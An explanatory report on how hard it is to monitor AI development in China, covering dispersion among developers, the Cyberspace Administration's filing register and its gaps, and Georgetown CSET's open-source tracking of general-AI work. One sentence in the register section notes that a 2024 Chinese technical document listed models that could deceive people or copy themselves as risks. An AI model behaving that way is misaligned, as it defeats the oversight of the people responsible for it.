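# Competition among Chinese AI developers and the difficulty of monitoring AI development worldwide

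## What monitoring requires, and who develops AI in China

Many organisations in China develop artificial intelligence (AI). Internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. So do start-ups such as DeepSeek, the phone maker Xiaomi, state laboratories, universities and some military suppliers. They compete for users, staff, money and chips, and none of them dominates. Foreign governments watch them to judge how strong Chinese technology is and whether export controls on chips are working. AI safety researchers watch them to learn how fast dangerous abilities spread. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would need a way to check whether the other complied.

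Monitoring means finding out, from outside an organisation, who is developing AI, with what resources, and how capable the results are. Verification is monitoring to check that a party is keeping an agreed rule. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, so a bank that only runs somebody else's model is not a developer. Dispersion is the spread of development across many organisations, with none dominant. It gives a monitor more places to look, but how much harder it makes monitoring depends on what the monitor is looking for.

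### What a monitor wants to know

A monitor may want to know which developers exist, what resources they have, what they intend, and what their models can do. Each question requires different evidence, and a monitor who can answer one may not be able to answer the others.

The easiest thing to establish about any developer that wants customers is that it exists, because it has to advertise. Developers also leave traces in company registers, research papers, job advertisements and model uploads. A laboratory that works for a single state client leaves fewer traces.

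A developer's resources include staff, money, data and, above all, compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Developers often do not publish how much they use, so outsiders estimate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes how the research group Epoch AI does this. Epoch works from the hardware and how it was used, or calculates the number of arithmetic operations from the model's design and training data. When it can do neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method infers compute from capabilities, so its estimates cannot be used as an independent check on those capabilities.

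To assess a model's capabilities, a monitor needs access to it. Anyone can download, run and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has made public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, if at all. Developers publish their own test scores, but these need checking. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the US government's testing body found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

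Intentions are the hardest to monitor, partly because they change. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was one of the country's loudest advocates of closed models. But in June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly, which Meinhardt and colleagues attribute partly to competitive pressure. A monitor who had predicted Baidu's plans from his speeches would have been wrong, even though nobody had hidden anything.

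The most important information depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Monitoring a cap on compute would require knowing who the developers are and what resources they have, while monitoring a ban on a dangerous ability would require testing the models. Advance warning of a new project depends heavily on knowing developers' intentions.

The organizations that monitor AI development also vary widely. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit informants, which gives them the best chance of learning a plan that a developer conceals, but outsiders can rarely check their conclusions. Government testing bodies, mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, examine the models they can obtain. Independent researchers at universities, think tanks and newsletters rely on open-source intelligence,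 a term unrelated to open-source software that means intelligence from public material such as papers, job advertisements and tenders. Chinese regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, which keeps a register of generative AI services, can demand documents that no foreigner could, but they gather them for domestic purposes, and foreign governments are not entitled to what they learn.

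### The size of the sector

In December 2026, Wei Wei, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said China had more than 6,600 AI enterprises and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $179 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Tang (2026), in *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%*, had already reported both figures in August, citing the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT counted firms as of the end of June, while its figure for the industry's size covered 2025.

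Most of these firms are not developers. In CAICT's breakdown, applications make up 55% of the industry and infrastructure 38%. Models and the software frameworks for building them make up 7%, although that layer nearly tripled in 2025. Revenue is also concentrated, with about 300 listed companies earning about 70% of it, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025).

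Counts of China's AI firms also vary. China Daily gave a figure of over 5,100 in July 2025. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives 6,003 for September 2025, citing CAICT. The difference of about 900 seems more likely to come from different definitions or older data than from two months of growth. Tong's figure for the United States is 13,725, more than twice the Chinese one, so having many AI firms is not unique to China.

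AI researchers in China are also hard to count. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) cites an analysis by the data company Digital Science that estimates there are 30,000 active AI researchers in China. Zhang (2025), in an article for the news site TMTPost, reports 52,000 in 2024, based on a different study. The international talent figures in the AI Index do not help, because the company that supplies them does not identify talent in China.

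The gap is wider still for publications. Stanford HAI attributes to China 17.8% of about 258,000 AI papers from 2024, or roughly 46,000. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) gives 273,900 Chinese papers for the same year, six times as many, and a world share of 29%. Much of the difference must come from what each source counts, since Stanford HAI includes only English-language papers in computer science. Stanford HAI also has no country for 39.3% of its papers. If those papers are distributed among countries like the rest, its figure for China's share also rises to about 29%. The two sources may therefore differ greatly on the number of AI papers but not on China's share of them.

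### The types of developer

The large internet companies have the most money and the most users. Doubao, an assistant made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 172 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance has since discussed spending up to 70 billion dollars in a single year on data centres and chips. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and sells cloud computing to businesses that run them. Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan also train their own models.

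Tech Buzz China, a newsletter that covers the industry, follows ten developers that it places at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date. Five belong to larger consumer companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan) and five are start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. The start-ups have no app with hundreds of millions of users through which to distribute a model, so they build an audience from nothing, sell to businesses one at a time or go through another company's cloud. Some are not fully independent, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which still finances it, and Moonshot and Zhipu have both taken money from Alibaba and Tencent.

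Some electronics makers also develop AI models. Xiaomi trains the MiMo models, and Huawei makes the PanGu models and the Ascend chips on which other developers increasingly depend. Other phone makers offer AI assistants without being developers themselves. Honor and OPPO get underlying models from StepFun, so counting them as separate developers would count StepFun's work more than once.

The line between state and private AI laboratories in China is often blurred. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018 to pool computing power and research staff. It has trained its own language model, and its machines helped Huawei develop PanGu, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from MERICS, a German think tank on China. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an American study of Chinese industrial policy, lists the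 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab among the public research bodies. It also classes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a public developer, whereas Meinhardt and colleagues place it among non-profit or university-based laboratories.

Universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences employ the most researchers. By Zhang's count, the Academy has 3,453, Tsinghua University 2,667 and Peking University 2,123, compared with 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. The number of papers an organisation publishes is a poor guide to whether it trains the strongest models. Of the 95 models worldwide that Epoch AI judged notable in 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia alone and five from collaborations between the two. A monitor who ranked Chinese organisations by research output would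 spend much of their effort on institutions that train few leading models, though these institutions also teach the people who train them.

### What drives the competition

Chinese commentators call the rivalry *neijuan*, or "involution", a contest in which everybody works harder and hardly anyone gets ahead. In *China's AI Involution*, INSEAD Knowledge's account of a 2025 panel discussion, Ming Liao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong doubts that the country needs so many language models, but expects the survivors to be strong competitors abroad.

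Chinese developers compete most visibly on price. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 Pro model by 75% from June 2026, to $0.35 per million input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by). Tech Buzz China interprets the cut more as a way to prove that Chinese chips and storage work at scale than as simple discounting. Either way, competitors without a profitable parent company have to respond.

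Training is expensive, which pushes start-ups towards the stock market. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, according to Caixin. Zhipu and MiniMax both filed to list in Hong Kong that December and have since gone public. Their share prices now move whenever a competitor releases a model. Both fell by about 9% on the day in April 2026 when DeepSeek previewed V4. J.P. Morgan considered the fall an overreaction because the release also showed that Huawei's chips could run a model of that class, which would help every Chinese developer short of compute. The listings help monitors because listed companies have to publish accounts.

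Local governments compete as well. According to RAND, cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up AI laboratories, and local authorities offer investment funds and vouchers for subsidised compute. The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) claims that the capital had 2,400 AI firms in 2024, half the national total. Hangzhou has DeepSeek and a group of robotics and games companies that the Chinese press calls the city's "little dragons". By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning computing centres for AI, according to MERICS. Despite this spending across the country, Tang reports that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together account for over 80% of the industry.

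Some people in China think the dispersion has gone too far. MERICS counts 79 large Chinese models by May 2023, at the start of what the press called the "battle of a hundred models". At the 2024 national political meetings, the computer scientist Zhang Yunquan complained that this contest had scattered scarce computing power. He wanted the state to concentrate it, as the state had concentrated resources for the Mao-era nuclear weapons and satellite programme.

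The market has since consolidated a little. 01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, stopped training large general models in mid-2024 and turned to products for particular industries. Alibaba later absorbed 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams. Baichuan, started by the founder of the search engine Sogou, began cutting back its general models at the end of 2024 to concentrate on health care. Meinhardt and colleagues still named both companies in December 2025 among the start-ups pursuing open models. Including Baichuan was defensible because it continued to work on medical AI, but even a careful list of developers can be a year out of date.

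### Does dispersion hinder monitoring?

The case that it does rests on simple probability. Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of tracking any one developer adequately, and suppose that success or failure with one has no bearing on the next. The chance of missing at least one of *n* developers is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 95% chance of success with each developer, its risk of failing with at least one is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty. Reducing the risk for twenty developers to 5% would require a 99.7% chance of success with each. The 95% figure is illustrative. Nobody has measured the real one, which surely varies by developer and by whether the monitor is trying to establish a developer's existence, resources, capabilities or intentions.

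A raw count of developers exaggerates the problem, however, because it gives a laboratory with a handful of chips the same weight as Alibaba. Economists who study concentrated markets have a standard correction. They square each firm's share of the market, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Applied to AI this gives the effective number of developers. Take nine developers, again with invented shares: one with 30% of all development, others with 20%, 15% and 10%, and five with 5% each. The squares add up to

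0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 5 × 0.0025 = 0.175

and one divided by 0.175 is 5.7. The nine are as dispersed as 5.7 developers of equal size would be.

Real data allow a rough calculation. In Stanford HAI's chart of notable models in 2025, Alibaba has 11, DeepSeek and Tsinghua have four each, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu have three each, and MiniMax has two. Ant Group, Baidu and a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong have one each. The effective number of these ten organisations is 5.8, or 5.2 if Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, is counted as part of Alibaba. The effective number of American organisations in the same chart is 4.5. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* describes Chinese development as more distributed than American development, and on this evidence it is modestly more distributed.

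The estimate is sensitive to missing developers. The chart shows only twenty organisations worldwide, and each further Chinese developer with a single notable model would add about 0.3 to the estimate. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and does not claim that its list is complete. Counting models also doesn't measure how much compute went into each. Compute would be a better measure of size, but no one has complete figures.

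A more basic objection to the weighting is that an agreement can fail because of one developer that nobody was watching, and a small organisation with a good idea may not stay small. Small developers deserve little weight if the concern is how much Chinese AI development escapes notice. With a 95% chance of detecting each developer, the monitor can expect to miss 5% of all activity whether five organisations share it or twenty. But for judging whether an agreement could fail, the 64% is more accurate than the effective number suggests.

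It would be closer still if the twenty chances were independent, but Chinese developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and answer to the same regulators. Tech Buzz China, which has tracked twelve developers, finds that former DeepSeek staff lead work at both ByteDance and Xiaomi, that there are more links to Tsinghua than to the next three universities combined, and that Alibaba has invested in five of the twelve. The pool of staff is also increasingly domestic. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of the researchers who took a first degree in China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. A monitor who understands one company's suppliers and staff therefore also knows something about its competitors.

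When a monitor tracks several developers through the same source, it fails less often but misses more developers each time. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of twenty developers, it misses one on average, whether or not those chances are linked. If they are independent, the monitor will often miss a few developers, but missing all twenty is practically impossible. If the developers fall into five groups of four, and the monitor sees each group whole or not at all, the chance of missing any developer falls to 23%, but each failure conceals at least four. If everything depends on one source, the monitor fails only 5% of the time, but it then misses all twenty. A regulator that closed a public register, or a chip supplier that stopped reporting its sales, could cause a monitor to miss many developers at once.

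One counterargument is that competition makes developers easier to observe. Rivals publish models, papers and test results to win users and staff, and a monitor can read and test these without permission.

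## China's register of generative AI services

Competition gives Chinese developers reasons to publish their work, and the law requires them to report some of it. A company must file a chatbot, image generator or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in mainland China. The CAC publishes a list of the services that complete this process. This register is the closest thing outsiders have to an official directory of Chinese AI, although the CAC designed it to control what the public reads and sees.

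### How a service gets on the list

China's filing requirement first covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or video app. From March 2022, companies had ten working days after launch to file any that could sway public opinion. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) reported that the public part of the first filings, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, usually ran to a single page. In January 2023 the requirement was extended to "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates text, images, sound or video. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023, and their Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

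The 2023 measures repeated the older rules on paper, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found two procedures running side by side. Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from the compliance firm AppInChina, allows up to 40 working days for it. The newer filing for generative AI services is much harder, because officials test the model before it goes online.

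A company that only calls somebody else's model has an easier route. If that model has already completed the newer filing, the company registers its product with a local office of the CAC. A company that trains a model, fine-tunes one or runs a copy on its own servers needs the full filing, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026). Chinese officials use separate words for a filing (*bei'an*) and a registration (*dengji*), but English-language reports often mix them up.

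For a full filing, the developer applies to the provincial office, which passes the application to Beijing. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The developer also creates accounts that officials can use to try the model.

A national standard describes what these documents should contain. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains the May 2024 draft, which listed 31 risks, called for 2,000 test questions and required a model to refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse. Provincial offices often wanted higher scores, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect in November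 2025.

Review of a new model usually takes two to five months. If officials are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and tries again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many developers are stuck at that stage. Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw it as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that regulators had turned it into something like licensing by withholding acceptance. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for 2024.

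### Totals in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives cumulative totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations at the end of October. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reported 64 filings by December 2023 and 302 a year later.

The additions since then appear below. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The January to April figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its entry for March and April. The May to August figures are derived from the totals that Sabio gives for June and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives for August.

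| Period | New filings | New registrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (whole year) | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |

Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, and their share of new entries rose from about half at the start of the year to 63% in September and October. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from companies that put existing models to new uses rather than from developers.

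The basic rule has not changed since 2023, but the CAC now distinguishes more kinds of service. Since the summer, it has identified services that run on phones in its notices. Three that appeared in September belong to Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, which has Honor as a customer, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The November notice also includes a service that simulates human interaction, a category for which China issued separate rules in 2026.

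Provincial offices publish their own lists between the national notices. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reports one such update from August. A monitor who follows these lists can learn of a new service weeks before it appears in a national notice.

### Two analyses of the records

In April 2025 the research firm Trivium China put all the published records of generative AI tools into one spreadsheet. Trivium's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counts 3,739 tools, of which 3,234 came from the older deep-synthesis filings and 505 from the newer list. The tools belonged to 2,353 named companies, or roughly 2,000 once Trivium allowed for subsidiaries. About 650 of these offered tools to other businesses, which Trivium takes as a rough sign of more advanced work. Each record contains little more than a name, an owner, a province, a date and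 a short description.

Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, more than any other company. Tencent had 52, and the games company NetEase had 37. DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just surprised observers worldwide, had three, as did Moonshot. Alibaba's total included a customer-service bot for its shopping site, a tool that writes up meetings and an algorithm that makes dance videos. The number of records mostly reflects how many subsidiaries and apps a company has.

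A monitor who used these records to measure developers' size would conclude that Chinese AI was far more dispersed than it is. Trivium's figures imply an effective number of developers between about 120 and 700, depending on how evenly the smaller companies share the remaining records, compared with 5.8 in the calculation from notable models.

*China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, builds partly on Trivium's work and extends it to more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025. Qian kept two datasets. One covers generative AI services and separates newly developed or fine-tuned models from products that use an existing model unchanged. The other covers deep-synthesis algorithms, and Qian used it to see what the leading developers were building. Qian left out recommendation algorithms and warns that the data still contain gaps and errors.

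In Qian's data, private companies have dominated both development and deployment since 2023. State bodies have become more active but mostly build specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University. Trivium had attributed 22% of its records to organisations with state ties, using a broad definition that included companies in which a state fund holds a minority stake. Estimates of state involvement depend heavily on the list used. Qian credits China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, with three models, while Trivium had found 41 records for it seven months earlier.

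The two analyses agree more closely on geography. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of the models and deployments in Qian's data and nearly 80% of Trivium's records. This narrows the area a monitor has to search, though a company's registered address may be far from the data centre where it trains its models.

Qian also found that filings jumped after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Filings to deploy existing models rose about three months later, and filings for new models rose about six months later. Allowing for review times, companies probably applied to deploy existing models within about a month of the release and submitted new models one to four months after it. This fits reports that companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's model or to compete with it. The timing does not prove that R1 caused the jump, because filings were already rising and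 the records do not include companies' reasons for applying.

### Payments for filings

Some of the growth comes from local governments paying companies to file. According to Qian, dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The top reward is more than the approximately $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model.

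These payments can inflate the count if a company files a marginal product it would otherwise have dropped, splits one product into two, or files sooner. If a company files in Xuhui instead of Hangzhou to collect a payment, this distorts the provincial shares but not the national total. Nobody has measured how many filings exist only because of subsidies, and Qian only suggests that some may.

Local officials have their own reasons to want a high number of filings. The Beijing government boasts in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) of more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. But not all city subsidies depend on filings. Shanghai's citywide scheme for 2026 offers vouchers for computing power, model use and training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Such subsidies reward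 spending on AI, so they give companies less reason to pad the register.

### What the lists leave out

The register's most serious gap for anyone tracking capabilities is that it does not list new versions separately. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, as do successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen and of Moonshot's Kimi. The draft standard called for a new assessment after an "important" update but did not define the term. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one amended filing, although the leading developers release updated models every few months. New filings from those developers slowed in 2025, by Qian's account, even as the developers competed harder than ever to improve their existing models.

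The register covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank's internal assistant, a military system and a product that a Chinese company offers only abroad do not need a filing. Research models do not need one either if they are not offered to the public. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online.

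It is also hard to tell who trained each model. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers goes through the same filing process as the company that trained it. In Trivium's data, 971 records had "large model" in their names, and Trivium suspected that most were lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama. Even a well-known company may not have developed its model alone. The oil company PetroChina has a filing for its Kunlun model, but state media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek helped to develop it.

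Other Chinese institutions collect some of the missing information. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for projects on campus, records whether a team is training a model from scratch, fine-tuning one or building an application, as well as the name and origin of any underlying model. It covers projects that are still in development. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* requires model developers that list before they have much revenue to show that they lead their field, using evidence such as the size of their models and their recent rankings in major tests. A monitor may therefore learn more about a developer's strength from its prospectus than from its entry in the register.

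### How much the regulator knows

The CAC collects far more information about AI services than it publishes. Its filing system gathers details of how companies train their algorithms (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The draft standard required developers to keep licences, contracts or collection records for each source of training data. Officials can put questions to a closed model before any customer has used it, and they stay in contact with the company after launch. Foreign researchers may have no comparable information or access when a service is offered only in China.

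But most of this effort goes into political content. The keyword lists and the questions that a model must refuse cover politically sensitive or discriminatory material. A technical document from February 2024 also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. The draft standard that followed three months later dropped that passage and did not require testers to try to trick a model into misbehaving. None of the five attachments is mainly about computing power or general ability. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing told ChinaTalk that a developer may also be able to conceal non-compliant training data.

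A developer has to finish a model before submitting it. If Beijing ever helped to verify a limit on training, the filings would therefore reach its officials too late to stop a forbidden training run. The officials would also learn nothing from the filings about a model that the developer kept for internal use.

The number of companies strains even a regulator with legal powers. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full review only for riskier models. Developers completed about 20 filings a month that year and more than 65 a month in September and October 2026. Local offices now handle the simpler products, which reduces the work in Beijing but also spreads knowledge of the industry across many offices.

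The success of DeepSeek's R1 is a partial test of how well Beijing understood its own developers. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that it "seemingly surprised" China's leaders. By then the filing system for generative AI had been running for more than a year. The evidence is thin, since they infer the surprise from outside and officials at the CAC may have known more than the leadership did. Still, a system that checks whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics could easily fail to reveal that its developer was about to catch up with the best American laboratories.

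Beijing's response to DeepSeek shows that it can involve itself closely in a company's affairs once it takes an interest. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang began screening investors before they met DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees handed in their passports. Such contact can reveal a developer's plans and resources, which foreign governments would struggle to learn. Chinese officials have less of an advantage in judging what DeepSeek's open-weight models can do.

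## A Georgetown attempt to track Chinese work on general AI

A developer enters the Chinese register only when it has a service to offer. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, wanted to notice projects much earlier. *China's Advanced AI Research* (July 2022), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Daniel Chou and Brian Fleeger, tried to establish from public sources who in China was taking which steps towards general AI. Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China.

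The authors used "general AI" to mean software that can act on its own in situations nobody prepared it for. They avoided the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it suggests a copy of the human mind. Their definition covered conventional machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They began with ten Chinese organisations for each approach, from Baidu's research arm to a Shanghai hospital that treats depression with brain implants. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears twice, so the initial list has 29 names.

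The authors tried to identify developers and their intentions. They did not assess capabilities or try to measure progress towards general AI, because experts disagree about what that progress would look like.

### From database to alert

The team first built a database of people and organisations. They expanded the starter list with Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors found in a limited search of Chinese journals. They used email domains to confirm where the institute scientists worked. They then corrected errors and merged variant names so that one laboratory would not appear as several.

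Next they drew up two lists of indicators. The first covers what organisations do, including new buildings, bigger budgets, concentrations of computing power, suspicious purchases by the security ministries, and the disappearance of prominent researchers from public view. The second covers research topics, such as machine learning that reuses existing skills instead of learning completely new ones. A third list contains search terms, most of them in both English and Chinese. The published version has about 150 terms, and the authors expected to keep the number between 100 and 200.

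Software periodically searches for these terms in the database, in a large collection of scholarly literature and on the internet. The scholarly collection includes China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database. For the internet, the team used search engines, news feeds and its own crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically. Matches produce alerts, which analysts sort by hand. The authors rejected the idea that data science could do this alone. They thought the most useful material was in Chinese and needed people who could read it.

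In 2022 the system was still a pilot. Hannas and colleagues proposed a permanent team of 11, six of them linguists, and complained that no American agency was suited to run it.

### Earlier surveys and Xiamen University

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, had already tried to count general-AI projects worldwide. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) used only published information. According to GCRI, his sources included 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and searches of Google and Google Scholar. He recorded each project's country, size, type of institution, goals, military connections, attention to safety and whether it published its code. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Six were in China, and all six were small.

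Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise, adding the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and readers' suggestions as sources. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, including five in China. They searched mainly in English and described their total as a lower bound.

The wider search also raised the count for 2017 to 70 active projects, according to GCRI, so the first survey had missed at least 25. Baum had found at most 64% of the projects now known, compared with the 95% chance of success assumed in the earlier illustration. If a monitor had an independent 64% chance of finding each of five projects, it would miss at least one about 89% of the time. The risk is lower for large companies, because most of the projects the second survey added were small or medium-sized.

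Baum's 2017 list left out the Artificial Brain Laboratory at Xiamen University, on China's south-east coast. The laboratory appeared to have ended when its head, Hugo de Garis, retired around 2010. The 2020 survey also left it off the list of active projects. Hannas and colleagues checked again in 2021 and found that the university had a reinvigorated AI institute with an unusually high number of tenured and tenure-track posts. The institute worked with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and had announced jointly with Tencent that one of its specialities would lead to AGI. Five members of de Garis's team were still at the university. Researchers there had written 93 papers with Tencent staff, and their output on AGI topics had dipped only temporarily after his project closed.

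The authors present this as a success for their method. It did find activity that an English-language survey had not recorded, but the evidence for a general-AI project is thin, since many computer science departments study machine vision and work with Tencent. The authors admit that they found no "hot" AGI programme, then call this "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference matters a great deal for monitoring, because a university interested in general AI may lack the money and computing power to build it. The search also began with a known name, so it shows only that analysts can learn more about a place they already suspect, which is easier than finding one they have never considered.

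### Wuhan

The team gives Wuhan, an inland city with many universities, as an example of failure. In mid-2021 the team ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers each had published in Chinese-language journals in 2020. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249, behind the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 1,316. The team had followed Chinese AI for years but was surprised to see the school there, even though it had ranked first in 2015. Two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20.

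The team had overlooked other signs too. In 2020 it had compiled grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation for research on AI and the brain. The average grant was less than $120,000, but two scientists at Wuhan's Huazhong University of Science and Technology had received $10.2 million and $2.8 million. The team treated these as outliers and left them out of its totals. Since 2016 a professor at another Wuhan university had sponsored China's annual AGI conference, and a disproportionate number of attendees came from the city's institutes. The team also missed news from May 2021, when Wuhan opened an AI computing centre and the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform".

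Nobody had hidden any of this. The analysts failed because they were looking in the wrong places and chose to discard an anomaly that should have made them curious. Even when developers are open about their work, dispersion can hinder monitoring because analysts read most about the cities they already consider important.

But some of the missed signs were weaker than they look in hindsight. The School of Information Management is best known for library and information science, so its many papers may have had little to do with general AI. The two large grants paid for research on mapping the brain. The computing centre and the platform were better evidence, because they had both a stated goal and the machines to pursue it.

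*Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) examined the city again three years later. The AI computing centre had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024, and a supercomputing centre had opened next to it. Two new institutes worked in the same development zone. The Institute of Automation led one, which planned to employ 200 researchers and helped develop a large model called Zidong Taichu. Peking University led the other, which was building a "large-scale social simulator".

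The simulator models a society of millions of people, each represented by a software agent. Its developers say it can predict how people will react to a policy and warn the authorities early about social problems. They also hope that AI will become more general by learning from this simulated society and the real city, instead of only from text. They released version 1.0 in October 2024. The Georgetown authors expected the Chinese government to extend the system to other cities if it succeeded, since it often tests national programmes in one place first.

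Hannas and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the Wuhan project could matter far more than DeepSeek's earlier work. There is little public evidence for that so far. Claims about the simulator come mainly from the people building it and from Chinese state media, and none of the ten developers that Tech Buzz China places at the frontier has its headquarters in Wuhan. But the idea of AI that learns by acting in the world has spread. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move towards AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a route to AGI. If that route works, overlooking the Wuhan project will prove a more serious mistake than it seems today.

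### What papers and keywords miss

Paper counts are a poor guide to who trains the strongest models, and they favour universities. All 20 organisations in CSET's ranking are universities or parts of them, and the ranking lists a single school at Wuhan alongside entire universities.

Papers are more useful for learning who has relevant skills. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most described routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to general AI. The researchers behind this work formed a broad talent base, so a monitor who followed only a few famous scientists would miss much of it.

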